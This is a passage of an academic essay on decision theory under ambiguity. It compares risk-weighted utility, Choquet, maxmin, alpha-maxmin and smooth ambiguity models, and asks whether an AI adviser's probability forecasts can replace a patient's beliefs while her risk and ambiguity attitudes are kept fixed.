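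They believe this is a better account of what r is. Bob would rather hold $5 than a bet worth $5 on average, and he hedges his bets to bring that about. By Buchak's own test, an attitude that a person tries to make the world fit is a desire. The objection has force, but I wouldn't expect an adviser to need to settle it. Whichever side is right, the curve has to come from the patient, and asking her only how much she values full, partial and no recovery will not reveal it.

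Their version does restore a division into two parts. The patient's desires for chances are fixed, and a new forecast only changes which of them applies, so the AI can supply beliefs about the chances and the patient can supply everything else. But her part is much larger than under expected utility, because it includes a value for every chance of every prize. They also see no reason for the curves to have the same shape for different goods. A professional gambler may care only about average winnings in the casino and be extremely cautious with his health, which fits what Wakker and Deneffe found.

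The AI's 0.4 also means different things in different theories. Stefánsson and Bradley compare a coin known to be fair with a coin that is either double-headed or double-tailed. A person may be equally confident of heads in both cases and still pay more to bet on the fair coin. Risk-weighted utility cannot represent this preference, because the input to its risk function r is 0.5 for both coins. In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, a person can value the fair coin's one-half chance of winning differently from the other coin's prospect, which is either a certain win or no chance at all.

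The difference can reverse the advice to the patient. Suppose the risky treatment gives each patient a 0.4 chance of recovery. On either theory it is worth 0.16 to her, and she should decline it. Now suppose the treatment always works for people with a certain gene and never for anyone else, and the AI puts the probability that she has the gene at 0.4. Her risk-weighted utility is still 0.16. On Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, she has a 0.4 probability of a certain recovery and a 0.6 probability of none, so the treatment is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, and she should accept it.

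That result will strike many people as backwards, since it implies that a cautious patient welcomes uncertainty about the odds. Stefánsson and Bradley recognise that, more generally, a curve that rises most steeply near certainty implies a taste for unknown odds, and they say there is little evidence for such a taste. They therefore propose curves that flatten out for both chances and money, at different rates, so that the same person can avoid both risk and unknown odds.

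## Sets of probabilities and non-additive weights, where belief and attitude are fused

A risk function applies to a probability that a person already has. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices has no single probability for a black ball, so a theory of her choices needs something in its place. Two proposals from 1989 became standard. The economist David Schmeidler gave each event one weight and allowed the weight of two separate events together to differ from the sum of their weights. He and Itzhak Gilboa kept ordinary probabilities but allowed a person to hold many probability functions at once. Both proposals make belief substitution difficult, because the weights or probabilities inferred from her choices may already contain some of her caution. An adviser who replaces them with the AI's may remove caution she has or add caution she lacks.

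### Weights that need not add up

A *capacity*, ν, gives every event a weight from 0 to 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less weight than any event it includes. A probability is a capacity that also adds up, so the weight of "black or yellow" equals the weight of black plus the weight of yellow, but capacities in general need not add up.

Schmeidler's *Choquet expected utility* takes its name from the mathematician Gustave Choquet, who devised the integral it uses. It values an option much as Buchak's procedure does, starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement. The weight on an improvement is now the capacity of the event that brings at least that much:

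CEU(f) = u(x₁) + ν(x₂ or better)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + ν(xₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Rank-dependent utility is the special case in which ν(A) = r(p(A)) for a single probability function p.

For Ellsberg's urn, suppose a person gives red a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 1/6 each, "black or yellow" 2/3, and "red or yellow" and "red or black" 1/2 each. If the prize has a utility of 1, each bet is worth its weight. She therefore prefers red to black (1/3 against 1/6) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/2), which are the two preferences Ellsberg described.

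A person's choices identify ν uniquely, but no separate part of ν represents her attitude, so an adviser cannot hold that attitude fixed while changing her beliefs. If the adviser replaces ν with a single probability for each colour, this removes her caution along with her beliefs. If the AI reports a range instead, the adviser needs a rule for turning the range into a capacity, and any such rule already contains an attitude to ambiguity.

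### The worst case over a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *maxmin expected utility* starts from a set of priors C. The person works out an option's expected utility under every probability function in C and goes by the lowest:

MEU(f) = the minimum, over P in C, of EU_P(f).

Suppose she takes seriously every composition of the urn with between 15 and 45 black balls. The chance of black then ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, and she values a bet on black at 1/6.

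The *α-maxmin* rule, which goes back to a proposal by Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, also counts the best case:

V(f) = α·(lowest expected utility over C) + (1 − α)·(highest expected utility over C).

The aversion weight α is 1 for someone who follows maxmin and 0 for someone who looks only at the best case. Another person who allows for any number of black balls from 0 to 60 and has α = 0.75 would also value a bet on black at 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/6.

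| Bet | Choquet, with the weights above | Maxmin, 15 to 45 black balls | α-maxmin, 0 to 60 black balls, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The agreement holds for every option that depends on the colour of the ball, including those with three different prizes. So no choice about this urn could show whether the person ignores the extreme compositions and is as cautious as possible, or allows for all of them and is less cautious.

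The theories' axioms help to explain the overlap because they concern hedging. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 1/6 to her. If a fair coin decides which of the two she holds, her chance of winning is half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever the proportion of black to yellow, so the mixture is worth 1/3. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, start from a few basic conditions on preferences and vary only the response to such hedges. If a person always finds a mixture of two equally good options exactly as good as either of them, she maximises expected utility. If she is indifferent to mixing only when the options are comonotonic, she follows Choquet expected utility. If she always finds the mixture at least as good, she follows maxmin. The set of priors in maxmin therefore comes from an assumption about her liking for hedges,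 and Ghirardato and colleagues see this as the reason her view of the odds and her response to it seem impossible to separate in that theory.

Belief substitution is still well defined under maxmin. The adviser replaces the person's set of priors with the AI's range of probabilities and keeps judging each option by its worst case. The drawback is that this assumes everyone with a set of priors is as cautious as possible.

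### What a bet separates and what it leaves mixed

Ghirardato and Marinacci looked for the most general theory that still separates utility from something like belief. They call a person's preferences *biseparable* if a bet that gives x when event A occurs and y otherwise, with x the better outcome, has the value

u(x)·ρ(A) + u(y)·(1 − ρ(A)).

Here ρ is a capacity, called her willingness to bet. ρ(A) is roughly what she would pay, in euros, for a bet that pays one euro if A occurs. The theory places almost no restriction on her preferences among options with three or more outcomes, except that she must not prefer an option that does worse in every state. If at least one event makes a difference to her bets, ρ is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

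An adviser can therefore measure what outcomes are worth to the principal without first knowing her beliefs, whether she follows Choquet, maxmin or α-maxmin. Cumulative prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, falls outside the class because under it a person's willingness to bet on the same event can differ for gains and losses.

The willingness to bet, ρ(A), still mixes belief and attitude. Under Choquet expected utility, ρ(A) is the capacity of A. Under maxmin it is the lowest probability of A in the set, and under α-maxmin it is α times the lowest plus (1 − α) times the highest. ρ(A) can also include the risk function r. If a person is sure that A has a probability of 0.4, and r(p) = p², her willingness to bet is 0.16 on A and 0.36 against it. These add up to 0.52, although the odds are entirely clear to her.

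In *Ambiguity Made Precise*, Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997) call a person ambiguity averse if she is at least as inclined to take a sure outcome over an uncertain option as an idealised expected utility maximiser with the same utilities. They acknowledge that this definition also captures the discounting of known probabilities, and offer "chance aversion" as an alternative name. Filtering out that discounting would require something from outside the definition, such as a rich set of events that everyone agrees are unambiguous.

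An adviser can use the ticket lottery as such a device. A person's *matching probability* for an event is the known chance of a prize that she finds exactly as good as a bet on that event. For the person with r(p) = p², r cancels as it did for the patient, so her matching probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. These add up to 1, so her apparent dislike of ambiguity disappears.

The cancellation fails if she discounts known chances more heavily than unknown ones. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, describe people who judge events by the worst prior in a set and separately distort the chances in lotteries. Suppose such a person thinks an event has a chance between 0.4 and 0.6, and applies r(p) = p² only to lotteries with known chances. A bet on the event is worth 0.4 to her and a known even chance is worth 0.25, so she prefers the bet on the event. Her matching probability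 is about 0.63 both for the event and against it. An observer would conclude that she likes ambiguity, though she judges every event by its worst case.

### Two descriptions of one patient's caution

Even if a person treats known chances exactly as expected utility requires, her matching probabilities may not determine her attitude to ambiguity. Suppose the patient is indifferent between a bet that the risky treatment will work and a known 0.3 chance of the prize, and between a bet that it will fail and a known 0.5 chance. One description that fits these answers uses a narrow range of probabilities. She takes seriously every chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 and has full aversion, α = 1, so she values each bet by its worst case. That is a 0.3 chance of winning for the bet on success and a 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 chance for the bet on failure.

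A wide description fits just as well, with her probability of success ranging from 0.2 to 0.6 and α = 0.75. Betting on success is then worth 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The chance of failure runs from 0.4 to 0.8, so betting on failure is worth 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. The two descriptions give the same value to every option that depends only on whether the treatment works, because that value follows from the option's two outcomes and these two numbers.

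An AI with better evidence now reports that the chance of recovery lies between 0.35 and 0.45. Belief substitution replaces her range with the AI's and keeps her α. On the narrow description, the treatment becomes as good as a known 0.35 chance of recovery. On the wide description, it becomes as good as a known chance of 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.375. If an established treatment offers a known 0.36 chance of recovery, the narrow description implies that she should switch to it, and the wide description implies that she should not.

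For any range of width w, the matching probabilities for an event and against it add up to 1 − (2α − 1)·w. Here they add up to 0.8, so (2α − 1)·w = 0.2. Her choices determine this product and the middle of the range, 0.4, but not α and w separately. The range cannot extend below zero, so w is at most 0.8 and α is at least 0.625.

| Aversion weight α | Range that fits her choices | Value before the AI reports | Value if the AI reports 0.35 to 0.45 | Value if the AI reports 0.1 to 0.7 |
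|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.625 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3875 | 0.325 |

The last column matters most for an adviser who assumes maxmin, because that adviser would mistake a modestly cautious patient with a wide range for a fully cautious one with a narrow range. If an AI then reports a wide range to reflect its own ignorance, the adviser applies full caution to that range and values the treatment at 0.10, while the patient's own attitude might value it at 0.25 or more. The two descriptions of the patient would give the same value only if the AI reported a single probability.

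Observed behaviour leaves the same question open. Ghirardato and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Tversky in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley priced bets on the temperature in San Francisco and in Istanbul, each with a $100 prize. On average, they would pay about $41 for the San Francisco bets and about $25 for the Istanbul ones. We cannot tell from these prices alone whether the pedestrians had a wider range of probabilities for Istanbul or were more averse to uncertainty about an unfamiliar city.

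Adding more events does not generally remove the problem. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proves that the values of α that fit a person's preferences always form a closed interval, which may be a single point. In his example with three states, the sets of priors are balls around the distribution (3/8, 1/4, 3/8). A radius of 1/16 with α = 1, a radius of 1/8 with α = 3/4 and a radius of 1/4 with α = 5/8 all represent the same preferences. Hartmann also reports a result of Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq that, unless a single prior would fit, the possible values of α are all above one half, all below it or all equal to it. So an adviser can learn from choices whether a person gives the worst case more weight than the best case, but may not learn the exact weights.

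### The comparisons that hedging cannot reverse

Ghirardato and colleagues tried to recover a person's view of the odds before describing her attitude to ambiguity. They define an option f as *unambiguously preferred* to g if she prefers f to g and still does when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Ambiguity plays no part in the preference if no such hedge can reverse it.

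The patient values the risky treatment at 0.3, so she prefers a known 0.35 chance. Her ranking reverses when each option is mixed equally with a bet that the treatment will fail. The treatment mixed with this bet gives a 0.5 chance of the prize whatever happens, while the known chance mixed with it gives 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.425. Her preference for the known 0.35 chance was therefore not unambiguous. No mixture reverses her preference for the treatment over a known 0.25 chance.

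Unambiguous preferences satisfy the independence condition that Ellsberg's choices violate, but they leave many pairs of options unranked. Ghirardato and colleagues extend a result by the economist Truman Bewley to show that such preferences correspond to a unique set of priors, C. Option f is unambiguously preferred to g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in C. One person perceives more ambiguity than another if her set contains the other's. The economist Klaus Nehring had proposed the same unambiguous preference relation at a conference in 1996, defining it as the largest part of a person's preferences that satisfies independence.

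For the patient, C runs from 0.3 to 0.5. This does not show that the narrow description is right, because the result follows from how the method defines ambiguity. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014, *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*) point out that the method counts as unambiguous every preference that mixing cannot reverse, and so yields the smallest set of priors compatible with the person's choices. A patient who thinks chances from 0.2 to 0.6 are possible, with α = 0.75, would make the same choices, so the method would assign them the same set.

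Ghirardato and colleagues speak only of *revealed* ambiguity and attach no objective meaning to the set of probabilities C. Their method classifies a person who notices ambiguity but disregards it as perceiving none, and a person who makes Allais's choices as perceiving more than she does. This hardly matters for predicting her bets. But an adviser who plans to replace her beliefs needs to know which part of the description is belief, and the method settles that by definition.

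### An aversion weight for each option

With C in hand, Ghirardato and colleagues can express the person's whole attitude to ambiguity. The value she gives an option always lies between its lowest and highest expected utility over C, so some weight a(f) puts it there:

V(f) = a(f)·(lowest expected utility of f over C) + (1 − a(f))·(highest expected utility of f over C).

This *generalized Hurwicz representation* covers Choquet, maxmin and other models. For a given C, a person with higher weights a(f) is more ambiguity averse. The weight can differ between two options unless they rank the priors in C in the same order.

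A disease with three subtypes shows how much the weight can vary. Suppose the patient has no idea which subtype she has, allows for every distribution over the three, and follows α-maxmin with α = 0.75. A treatment that cures only subtype 1 and one that cures subtypes 1 and 2 are both worth 0.25 to her, since each might fail and might succeed. She is indifferent between them, which is an odd consequence of complete ignorance. If an option's results differ across all three subtypes, she in effect gives probability 0.75 to the subtype where it does worst and 0.25 to the one where it does best. The set C consists of all such distributions and their averages, which are the distributions that give no subtype more than 0.75.

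The single-subtype treatment therefore has a chance between 0 and 0.75 of curing her, and its value is 0.25 only if the weight on the worst case is 2/3. The two-subtype treatment has a chance between 0.25 and 1, so the same value requires a weight of 1. The patient's attitude appears to differ between the two treatments even though it is constant.

If the AI now reports that each subtype has a chance between 0.2 and 0.5, the two-subtype treatment has a chance of success between 0.5 and 0.8. Its value is 0.5 with the weight of 1 and 0.575 with her original α. An established treatment with a known 0.55 chance of success is therefore better with the weight of 1 and worse with her original α.

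This happens in finite problems generally. Ghirardato and colleagues added an axiom meant to make the weight constant. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues showed in *The α-MEU model* that when there are finitely many states, an α-maxmin preference satisfies all the axioms only if α is 0 or 1. Intermediate values are possible when the states form a continuum, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. An adviser's forecasts often cover a short list of possibilities, and there the method does not allow a single aversion weight unless the person considers only the worst case or only the best.

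The weights carry over between even fewer options if attitudes to ambiguity can depend on the stakes. All the theories so far rule this out. For example, if someone with a linear utility for money is indifferent between $3 and an ambiguous bet that pays $10, she must also be indifferent between $300 and the same bet paying $1,000. *Rational preferences under ambiguity* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Ghirardato and colleagues, 2011) drops that requirement. It still derives a unique C and a unique weight for each option whose expected utility varies over C, but two options are guaranteed the same weight only if they have the same expected utility under every prior in C.

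The weight is also calculated from the value the person already gives the option. It equals the difference between the highest expected utility and that value, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest expected utilities. An adviser therefore cannot use the formula to predict how the person would value the option after the AI has changed the range of expected utilities.

### Separating belief from attitude with further evidence

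Later work recovers a constant α by adding something to the choices, for example an assumption about the shape of the set. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant studied preferences that fit a set built from one probability function P and a degree of doubt ε, as Hartmann describes. The set contains every mixture with weight 1 − ε on P and ε on an arbitrary distribution, and a bet on any uncertain event A is worth (1 − ε)·P(A) + ε·(1 − α).

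Suppose a patient's matching probabilities for three subtypes are 0.40, 0.28 and 0.22, and for "subtype 1 or 2" 0.58. The first two add up to 0.68, which exceeds 0.58 by ε·(1 − α), so ε·(1 − α) = 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from each of the three leaves a total of 0.60, which is 1 − ε, so ε = 0.4 and α = 0.75. An adviser could keep that α and take a new P and a new ε from the AI. But the values of ε and α depend on the assumed shape of the set. Every distribution in this set gives each subtype a positive probability, so by Hartmann's results a larger set of a different shape, with a lower α, would fit the same choices.

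Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq take as given both a person's choices and the comparisons she regards as uncontroversial. These comparisons may leave many options unranked. An adviser can ask the patient directly whether the risky treatment is clearly better than a known 0.25 chance of recovery, as well as which she would choose. The treatment is clearly better if her range starts at 0.3, but not if it starts at 0.2.

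The set of priors can still be defined from choices if the person faces a long series of similar cases. Danan and colleagues describe such a definition by Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo, in which a prior belongs to the set if the person does not rule out long-run frequencies close to it. This set is at least as large as that of Ghirardato and colleagues, and it can separate the patient's two descriptions. Suppose she is offered a prize that she keeps unless the treatment's long-run success rate, among many patients like her, is below 0.3. If her range is 0.3 to 0.5, she regards the prize as certain. If it is 0.2 to 0.6 and α = 0.75, the offer is worth only as much to her as a known 0.25 chance of the prize, because under some of her priors she is sure to lose it.

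Even once α is identified, the adviser has to assume that it stays the same after the AI reports, because the axioms describe a person's preferences at one time. The longer working paper *Ambiguity from the Differential Viewpoint* characterises a rule that updates every prior in the set by Bayes's rule when new information arrives. That rule applies to the set of priors, which the AI would replace, but does not determine what happens to the aversion weight α.

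Nehring later doubted that the weight is the right thing to look for. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), he complains that theorists who start from choices alone tend to overlook ambiguity itself and focus on ambiguity aversion. He starts instead from a set of reasonable priors, which leaves some options unranked, and asks how a rational person should choose among the unranked options.

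His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. Following a faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does and −1 if none does. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. A completely ignorant person with α = 0.75 values each faith at −6 and a secular life at −7.5, so she would choose a faith. But she has no reason to pick one faith over another, and a random choice among forty has an expected utility of −10.5 if some god exists and −1 if none does, which is worse than a secular life in both cases.

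Nehring concludes that she should live a secular life. His argument depends on all forty faiths being available, and he accepts that a rational choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. On his account, an adviser could take the range of probabilities from the AI, but an aversion weight measured on pairs of bets would not be enough to determine a choice from a longer list.

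## The smooth ambiguity model and whether an ambiguity attitude travels between situations

Under maxmin and α-maxmin, only the best and worst probabilities in a person's range affect her choice, and the width of that range often can't be inferred from her choices. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a model in which every probability she considers possible affects her choice, weighted by how likely she thinks it is to be correct. They designed it to separate the ambiguity a person perceives from her attitude to it. Of the theories that include an ambiguity attitude, theirs comes closest to a three-way division, in which the AI supplies one function and the principal supplies two.

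The value of an option f is

V(f) = μ(p₁)·φ(EU₁(f)) + μ(p₂)·φ(EU₂(f)) + … + μ(pₙ)·φ(EUₙ(f)),

where EUᵢ(f) is the expected utility of f, calculated with u, if pᵢ is the correct probability distribution. The function μ is a *second-order belief*, a probability distribution over which probability distribution is correct. The ambiguity function, φ, always increases. If it flattens out as it rises, the person dislikes not knowing the odds, just as a utility function that flattens out makes her dislike risk. If φ is a straight line, she maximises expected utility.

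### The patient with a second-order belief

Suppose the patient thinks the risky treatment has either a 0.2 or a 0.6 chance of bringing full recovery, and that each figure is equally likely to be right. Full recovery has a utility of 1, no recovery has a utility of 0, and φ is the square root. The treatment is then worth

0.5 × √0.2 + 0.5 × √0.6 = 0.611.

She values a known chance c at √c, so the treatment is as good to her as a known chance of 0.611², or about 0.373. That is 0.027 below the mean of the two chances, 0.4, because a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 is larger on the square-root scale than a rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

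An AI with better evidence now puts half its weight on 0.35 and half on 0.45. Belief substitution replaces her μ with the AI's and keeps her u and φ. The table gives the known chance that people with different ambiguity functions would find as good as the treatment, before and after the substitution.

| Ambiguity function | Half on 0.2, half on 0.6 | Half on 0.35, half on 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| φ(t) = t | 0.400 | 0.400 |
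| φ(t) = √t | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| φ(t) = −1/t | 0.300 | 0.394 |
| φ(t) = −1/t¹⁰ | 0.214 | 0.372 |

If an established treatment offers a known 0.38 chance, a patient whose φ is the square root should choose it before the report and the risky treatment afterwards. The mean chance is the same before and after the report, so an AI that reported only the mean would omit the range of possible chances to which φ applies. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the values approach the lowest chance in each column, and Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

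### Measuring φ with bets on the probabilities

The adviser must know φ before holding it fixed, but ordinary bets may not reveal it. Suppose the patient's matching probabilities are 0.373 for a bet that the treatment will work and 0.583 for a bet that it will fail. At least two descriptions of the patient fit these numbers.

| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity function | φ(t) = √t | φ(t) = −1/t |
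| Second-order belief | half on 0.2, half on 0.6 | half on 0.297, half on 0.502 |
| Bet that the treatment works | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Bet that it fails | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Full recovery if it works, partial recovery (0.25) if not | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| The treatment, if the AI puts half on 0.1 and half on 0.7 | 0.332 | 0.175 |

No one could answer questions precisely enough to tell 0.540 from 0.539, yet given the AI's report, the treatment is worth nearly twice as much under one description as under the other.

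Klibanoff and colleagues add a second kind of option, whose outcome depends on which probability distribution is correct. For example, the patient gets full recovery if the higher of her two chances is the right one, and partial recovery if the lower one is. Under description A, that option is as good as a known 0.56 chance, and under description B, a known 0.40 chance. They assume that people rank such options by expected utility, with μ as the probabilities and φ applied to u as the utilities. Preferences over these options therefore determine μ and φ uniquely, apart from the choice of scale for φ.

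### Epstein's two urns

*A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) attacks that assumption with a thought experiment. An urn holds three balls, one red and each of the others blue or green. Their colours depend on a draw from a second urn, which also holds three balls, one labelled r and each of the others labelled b or g. If the label drawn is r, the first urn gets one ball of each colour. If it is b, the first urn gets one red ball and two blue ones, and if it is g, one red and two green. The gambler knows this procedure but not how many b and g labels there are.

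She can bet on the colour or on the label. For colours, Epstein expects the choices Ellsberg described: red over blue, and "blue or green" over "red or green". He sees no reason for her to treat labels differently, so she should also prefer r to b, and "b or g" to "r or g". The model permits these choices about colours but not about labels. A bet on a label is a bet on which probability distribution is correct, and in the model she ranks those bets by a single probability function, μ. No single probability function fits both preferences, as with Ellsberg's own urn.

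Epstein adds that if she were more cautious about one urn, it should be the label urn. She knows nothing about the split between b and g, whereas the procedure guarantees blue at least a 1/9 chance, since the label is r a third of the time and a third of the balls are then blue. A defender could reply that economists care about bets on colours and use bets on labels only as a technical aid. Epstein answers that μ and φ are unique only because of the bets on labels, so without them there is no justification for reading μ as ambiguity and φ as attitude.

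### Scenarios I and II

Epstein then compares two scenarios that differ in what the gambler knows. In scenario I, the label urn has 90 balls, 30 labelled r and the other 60 labelled b or g. In scenario II, she also learns that at least 20 balls are labelled b and at least 20 are labelled g. Epstein finds it intuitive that, in each scenario, she is indifferent between betting on b and betting on g, and prefers betting on r to betting on b. He also finds it intuitive that a bet on r is worth the same in both scenarios, and that a bet on b is worth more in scenario II, where she knows more about the odds.

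If she is the same person throughout, u and φ should be the same in both scenarios. But μ is also the same, because r has a known chance of one third and nothing favours b over g, so μ is one third for each label. With a square-root φ, a bet on blue is worth

(√(1/3) + √(2/3) + √0)/3 = 0.465,

or a known chance of 0.216, in both scenarios. The model can produce the higher value in scenario II only if φ changes. With φ(t) = t^0.6, for instance, the bet would be as good as a known 0.249 chance.

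An AI's report changes the information a patient has, just as the extra fact about the label urn changes the gambler's, so if φ changes in scenario II, it could not be held fixed in belief substitution. Epstein similarly sees no justification for taking values of φ from Ellsberg-style choices and using them to explain asset prices, as finance researchers had done. He does accept that the model can compare two people who have the same information and different φ.

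In a further variation, the gambler learns that the label urn's composition matches her own μ. Epstein argues that this should change neither her beliefs about the labels nor her attitudes, so her choices must stay the same. She then still values blue at 0.216, although she knows that its overall chance is one third. If so, her apparent ambiguity aversion is a failure to multiply the probabilities in a two-stage lottery, which he regards as arguably a mistake.

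### The reply

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein left the crucial information out of his description of the problem. In a decision model, a person learns by ruling out states. Epstein's states are the three colours, and his μ ranges over the three possible contents of the first urn. The fact that there are at least 20 of each label rules out none of them, so his μ cannot reflect it.

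They therefore use pairs of a label and a colour as states, and let μ range over the possible compositions of the label urn. Their version of that urn has six balls, two labelled r and the other four labelled b or g, so there are five possible compositions, from four b and no g to no b and four g. In scenario II, the gambler learns that there is at least one b and at least one g, so she rules out the two extreme compositions and updates μ by Bayes's rule. The table assumes that μ starts equal across the five compositions and that φ is the square root throughout.

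| Bet | Scenario I | Scenario II | She learns there are two of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, or label r | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Blue | 0.312 | 0.327 | 0.333 |
| Label b | 0.252 | 0.318 | 0.333 |

All of Epstein's rankings now follow. She prefers r to b, she is more cautious about labels than about colours, and blue gains value in scenario II with φ unchanged. Klibanoff and colleagues prove this for any φ that flattens out and any μ that treats b and g alike.

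The last column shows their answer about two-stage lotteries. When she learns the composition, μ puts all its weight on it, no ambiguity remains, and she values blue at exactly its overall chance. Suppose an AI adviser reports that half of all patients carry a certain gene, that the treatment works for 60% of carriers and 20% of the others, and that no test is available. If those frequencies are well established, the patient's chance is a known 0.4, and the treatment is worth 0.4 to her. If the AI is instead unsure which of two studies to believe, one finding a rate of 0.6 and the other 0.2, the treatment is worth 0.373 to her. The weights and chances are the same in both cases, so the AI must also report whether its weights describe a known frequency or its own uncertainty.

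Epstein had anticipated the larger set of states and objected that it makes the assumption about bets on compositions impossible to refute. If the label urn exists only in the gambler's mind, as her theory of how someone filled the real one, an analyst could always enlarge the set of states until her choices fit the model. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that a model may have implications that nobody can test in a particular setting, and that the bets are testable wherever the label urn physically exists. They add that if it exists only in her mind, Epstein's premise that a third of its balls are labelled r is just as unobservable. They also don't think the analyst may choose the states freely, since the states must include whatever relevant information the person has.

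They also deny that a person who ranks bets on compositions by expected utility must be indifferent to ambiguity about them. For the patient with the square root, a bet that the correct chance is 0.6 and a bet that it is 0.2 are each as good as a known 0.25 chance of the prize. These matching probabilities add up to 0.5 instead of 1, the same kind of shortfall that people show when they avoid Ellsberg's ambiguous colours.

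The last exchange concerns hedging. Two people who have never been in contact each fill an urn with 50 balls that can be red or blue. Epstein thinks someone averse to ambiguity could reasonably be indifferent between a bet on red from urn 1, a bet on red from urn 2, and a coin flip between the two bets, because unrelated urns do not hedge each other. He also expects her to prefer a known 50% chance of winning to a coin flip between bets on red from urn 2 and blue from urn 1. No φ that flattens out allows both the indifference and the preference. Klibanoff and colleagues accept the preference but reject the indifference, because mixing the bets halves her exposure to each urn, much as holding two unrelated shares reduces an investor's risk.

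Suppose each urn has 10 or 40 red balls with equal probability. With a square-root φ, either bet alone is worth 0.450 and a coin flip between them is worth 0.475. If the urns were certain to have the same composition, the coin flip would be worth only 0.450. Under maxmin, all these values would be 0.2. Klibanoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji which found that ambiguity-averse people tend to prefer the coin flip. For belief substitution, an AI advising on several treatments therefore has to say whether its doubts about them are connected, because separate reports on each would not determine what a combination is worth to the patient.

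### What remains in dispute

The reply shows that a fixed φ can accommodate new information, but only if μ is detailed enough to represent it. The table above shows how much this detail matters. Suppose an analyst keeps Epstein's coarser description, with a third on each label, and fits φ as a power of t to the value of a bet on blue. The fitted power is about 0.87 in scenario I and 0.96 in scenario II, so he concludes that the gambler has become less averse to ambiguity, although her φ was the square root all along. An adviser makes the same error if he measures φ using a coarse description of the principal's beliefs and then applies it to a detailed report from the AI.

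It isn't clear how detailed the description of the states should be. The model has the gambler treat the possible compositions of the label urn by expected utility, but Epstein's question can come up again if she learns how somebody chose that composition. Klibanoff and colleagues would enlarge the states again. This is consistent, but it means nobody can fix the right description before knowing what information may arrive. Denti and Pomatto, in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, see a related danger of infinite regress when μ represents a person's confidence in her own opinions. If she has beliefs about her beliefs, there is no clear reason to rule out a further set of beliefs about those.

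It also remains open whether a φ calibrated on urns applies to financial markets. Klibanoff and colleagues show that Epstein's examples don't rule this out, but the model's consistency can't establish that people have the same ambiguity attitude in both settings.

Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, cites experiments by Baillon and Placido, who found that people tend to become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off overall. A fixed φ can produce this kind of pattern. If φ is the square root, a person whose expected utility is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 loses 0.027 in utility because of the ambiguity, but only 0.013 if both values are 0.4 higher.

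Ozbek lets both μ and φ vary with how good an option is, then asks which choices would show that one or the other has changed. An adviser would want to know which it is. A change in μ doesn't affect belief substitution, because the AI's μ replaces the person's anyway, but if φ changes, the adviser would have to measure it at the level of well-being where the advice applies. Ozbek also warns that an analyst can fit a different φ at each level to someone whose choices are consistent with a single φ, so estimates that differ across levels don't prove that the person's attitude changes.

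### When choices reveal both μ and φ

Bets on probabilities are the most direct evidence of a person's ambiguity attitude, but people rarely face them. Epstein points out that someone who buys a share bets on its returns, not on which statistical law produces them. An adviser can invent bets on probabilities, as long as someone can eventually find out which probability was correct and pay the winner.

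Denti and Pomatto show that the adviser does not need a separate set of bets in those conditions. They call a set of probability laws *identifiable* if the state of the world would reveal with certainty which law is correct. This holds for an endless series of draws, where the long-run frequencies reveal the odds, and for a single draw from an urn that someone opens afterwards. Given identifiability and their axioms, ordinary choices determine μ and φ uniquely, apart from the scales of u and φ. The exception is a person whose φ is a straight line, because she maximises expected utility and her choices reveal only her average probabilities.

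Their method looks for the events that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. When two options differ only if such an event occurs, a person's ranking of them doesn't depend on the outcome they share if it doesn't occur. The same holds with the event and its complement exchanged. Ellsberg's colours fail this test because changing the shared outcome on yellow reverses the choice. Facts that would settle which probability law is correct pass it. An observer can therefore infer from a person's choices what she thinks she would need to know before trusting a probability.

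They also show that such a person behaves as though she had a single overall probability and a list of facts that would make her confident. This could suit an AI's report, which might give the patient a 0.4 chance of recovery and name the test result that would change it to 0.2 or 0.6. The theorem assumes that μ is spread over a continuum of laws, so it does not cover a patient with only two. Ozbek's method works with finitely many states, but it needs at least three laws, with no state possible under more than one. He finds that it does not extend to laws that share states, as the patient's do unless someone records afterwards which law was correct.

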